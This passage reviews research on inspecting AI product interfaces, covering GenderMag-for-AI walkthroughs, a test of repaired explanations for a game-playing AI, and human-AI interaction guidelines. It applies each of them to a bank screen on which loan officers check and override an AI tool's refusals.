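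All three teams used only Abi, to save time, so they never checked whether Tim would have had the same trouble. Some of the 83 faults may be ordinary usability faults, such as a confusing legend that might hold up everyone, which the teams explained in terms of Abi's styles. The total also depends on how much inspecting the teams did. The game team found 38 faults in three sessions, 25 of them in one session, while the cold-damage team found 12 in two. One or two of the researchers took part in each of these sessions, so a team working alone might find fewer. The researchers say their results don't generalise beyond these teams and products.

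### When the persona doubts the AI

In the first five sessions, the teams used the original walkthrough to find 54 faults but never considered that Abi might not believe the AI. The game team noticed this gap when the researchers asked how the method should change. Its members said that with ordinary software, a problem is the fault of either the user or the interface, but an AI product can also be wrong. They suggested splitting the walkthrough into two branches, one in which the persona believes the AI and one in which the persona doubts it. The researchers call the resulting versions GenderMag-for-AI.

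The researchers first put the split after each action. The irrigation team found this confusing, because asking first whether Abi understood the output seemed to make more sense, and went back to the original version. The researchers then moved the split to before the action, so that the team chooses what Abi should do if she believes the AI's last output and what she should do if she doesn't. The other two teams used this version for one session each and found 17 faults. That is no more per session than before, but the original version couldn't have revealed some of them.

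The cold-damage team found that its screen gave an Abi who doubted the AI nothing to do. One member explained the oversight: "The assumption is that you believe me." The game team considered a button for going back to earlier moves. It decided that an Abi who doubted the AI would press it to find out what had gone wrong, but one who believed the AI would have no reason to.

Two sessions are little evidence for a new method, and the teams unsurprisingly considered doubt when the form told them to. Even so, an override button is useful only to someone who doubts the tool, so any team designing a screen for overseers should include the second branch.

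A check of an overseer's screen needs to include a wrong recommendation, but a team could complete both branches without looking at one, because the branches depend on what Abi believes and not on whether the AI is right. The bank could go through one file on which the tool is right and one on which it is wrong.

| | The officer believes the tool | The officer doubts the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is right | Can she sign without needless steps? | What on the screen would show her that it is right? |
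| The tool is wrong | What on the screen would make her doubt it? | Can she find the evidence and override the tool? |

The roofer's refusal belongs in the bottom row. If an officer believes the tool, they are in the same position as the Abi who had no reason to press the button.

### Testing the repaired game

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* tested whether the game team's repairs helped real people. The 69 participants, mostly students at one university, had never taken an AI course. In two-hour sessions, 34 used the original interface and 35 the repaired one. They watched two AI players compete in three games on a 36-square board, where four in a row wins. Before certain moves by the blue player, they predicted where it would go and gave their reasons. Afterwards they wrote down any flaw they saw in its reasoning.

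The blue player gives each square a score, its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The original interface showed these scores in three graphs. Two of the repairs attracted the most comments. One displayed the exact chances of a win, loss or draw when the user pointed at a score, and the other permanently displayed a list of the five squares that had scored highest on the previous move.

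The researchers measured people's mental models by scoring particular statements in their written answers. For example, an answer gained 15 points for noting that the blue player ignores its opponent's moves and lost 15 for saying that the blue player was learning.

| | Original | Repaired | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-model score, everyone | 109.1 | 129.1 | 0.049, one-tailed |
| Mental-model score, people with three or more of Abi's styles | 112.8 | 141.1 | 0.030, one-tailed |
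| Mental-model score, women | 99.1 | 127.5 | 0.015, one-tailed |
| Times a participant drew on an explanation | 15.3 | 18.8 | About 0.06 |
| Gap between men's and women's median scores | 44 points | 24 points | None given |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.089 |

People who used the repaired version were more likely to notice that the blue player ignores its opponent and picks squares with high scores, and less likely to wrongly call it random. The repairs were meant for the Abi persona, but men's scores also rose slightly, possibly by chance. The researchers compare this to dropped kerbs, which cities built for wheelchair users and which also help people with prams.

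The evidence for better understanding is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in one direction only, because earlier studies had all found that GenderMag helped. The more usual two-tailed test would double the first p-value to about 0.10, and the overall gain in understanding would then be about as uncertain as the loss in prediction. The score also counts every time a participant made a statement, so people who wrote more could score higher without understanding more.

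The gap between women and men shrank by 45 per cent, but each median comes from fewer than 20 people. The researchers tested women's and men's gains separately but don't report testing whether the gap itself changed.

The researchers attribute the poorer predictions to the list of five squares. It showed the best squares for the previous move, and people with the repaired version chose their predictions from it more often than the others (p = 0.013). This helped when the game was continuing as before. But before the ninth move of the first game, the red player had changed the situation, and the blue player's next square, F3, wasn't on the list. Only 8 of the 35 people with the list predicted F3, compared with 20 of the 34 without it.

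The researchers describe this as a form of overreliance on an explanation rather than on advice. They suggest the list encouraged people to take a mental shortcut when they needed to compare several moves. They also distinguish knowing facts about a system from knowing how to work out what it will do, which takes practice. They question whether prediction was the right test, since many users never need to predict an AI's next step.

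A loan officer needs to notice when the tool's recommendation is wrong, but she doesn't need to predict its score. Neither the total mental-model score nor the prediction error measures this ability directly. The closest evidence is in three of the statements that earned points: that the blue player had miscalculated a square, had failed to follow its own scores, or had missed an important move. The two groups did not differ detectably in how many people made any of these statements. The repairs seem to have taught people how the AI works without making them clearly better at finding its mistakes.

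Like the roofer's winter statements, the list of squares accurately describes a situation that no longer holds. If the bank's team decided that Abi needed more information and added a permanent list of the tool's five main reasons for refusal, officers might understand the tool better but look less often at anything outside the list, such as the tax returns.

*From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design* (Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment that compared task success on two versions of an academic search engine, one with repairs based on a GenderMag inspection. Women and men both succeeded more often with the repaired version, and the gap in their success rates disappeared. This is better evidence that the method improves software, but completing a search is different from catching a wrong recommendation.

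### Checking a screen against guidelines

The other kind of inspection needs no persona. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) reduced 168 pieces of advice to 18 guidelines for AI products. Anderson and colleagues later used the same guidelines to compare people with different styles. In a test of the guidelines, 49 practitioners each looked for examples of all 18 in one of 20 popular products, which the researchers expected to take about an hour. The practitioners found 313 cases of a product following a guideline and 277 of a product breaking one. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page offers a library of examples and a workbook for choosing which guidelines to work on first.

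Several guidelines apply directly to the loan screen.

| Guideline | What an evaluator would look for |
|---|---|
| 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | An error rate, ideally for each type of work |
| 9. Support efficient correction | A quick way to enter the roofer's yearly income |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | No firm recommendation when income data are missing |
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | The reasons for the refusal |
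| 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Whether an override affects later recommendations |
| 18. Notify users about changes | A message after each update of the tool |

A list like this can reveal faults that a walkthrough of one application would miss, such as an update that nobody announced. But it doesn't show where in the task an officer would get stuck. An evaluator could find a reason for the refusal and consider guideline 11 satisfied, even though Abi would never click on the panel that contains it.

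Practitioners also disagreed about what they saw. One thought a navigation app had no room for social bias, while another pointed out that its walking times assumed a healthy person. Practitioners rated the guidelines on bias and social norms as the least clear. Amershi and colleagues suggest using a varied group of evaluators or a tool such as GenderMag. Some practitioners said they couldn't judge guidelines 10 and 14 (to adapt cautiously) in a single session. To check guideline 10 at the bank, somebody would have to find or create a file on which the tool is unsure.

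An early draft of the guidelines included telling the user when to take control and handing over to a person where appropriate. Evaluators found few examples of either in existing products, so the researchers treated both as cases of guideline 10 and dropped them as separate items. That makes sense for shopping sites and music apps, but a bank should restore both because the officer's main job is to take control at the right moment.

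The two methods complement each other, and the bank could use the guidelines to choose tasks for its walkthrough. For guideline 9, for instance, it could choose a task in which Abi has to correct the roofer's income.

### Faults that only users can confirm

An inspection lists possible faults but can't show how often each occurs. One fault might stop every officer, while another might trouble one in fifty. Suppose the bank's team predicts 20 faults, and a test with six officers confirms 12 of them and reveals six more. The team predicted two-thirds of the 18 faults found in the test. But it can't dismiss its other eight predictions as false alarms, because a fault that affects one officer in ten could easily affect none of the six.

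Inspection also can't show whether the persona resembles the people who will use the screen. The styles come from research on technology users in general, and the team adds the persona's other details from its own idea of a loan officer. The bank can compare the persona with its officers' answers to the GenderMag survey, and repeat the walkthrough as Pat if many of them have mixed styles. The five styles don't cover expertise. An evaluator who has never assessed a builder's accounts can't judge whether an experienced officer would find the winter income suspicious.

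A repair that fixes a fault found in a walkthrough may still not help officers catch the tool's errors. To find out, the bank has to compare the old and repaired screens in a test with planted errors. If officers with the new note open the tax returns more often but still sign the refusal, the repair has solved the problem the team examined, and the next walkthrough should start with what officers see when they open the tax returns.
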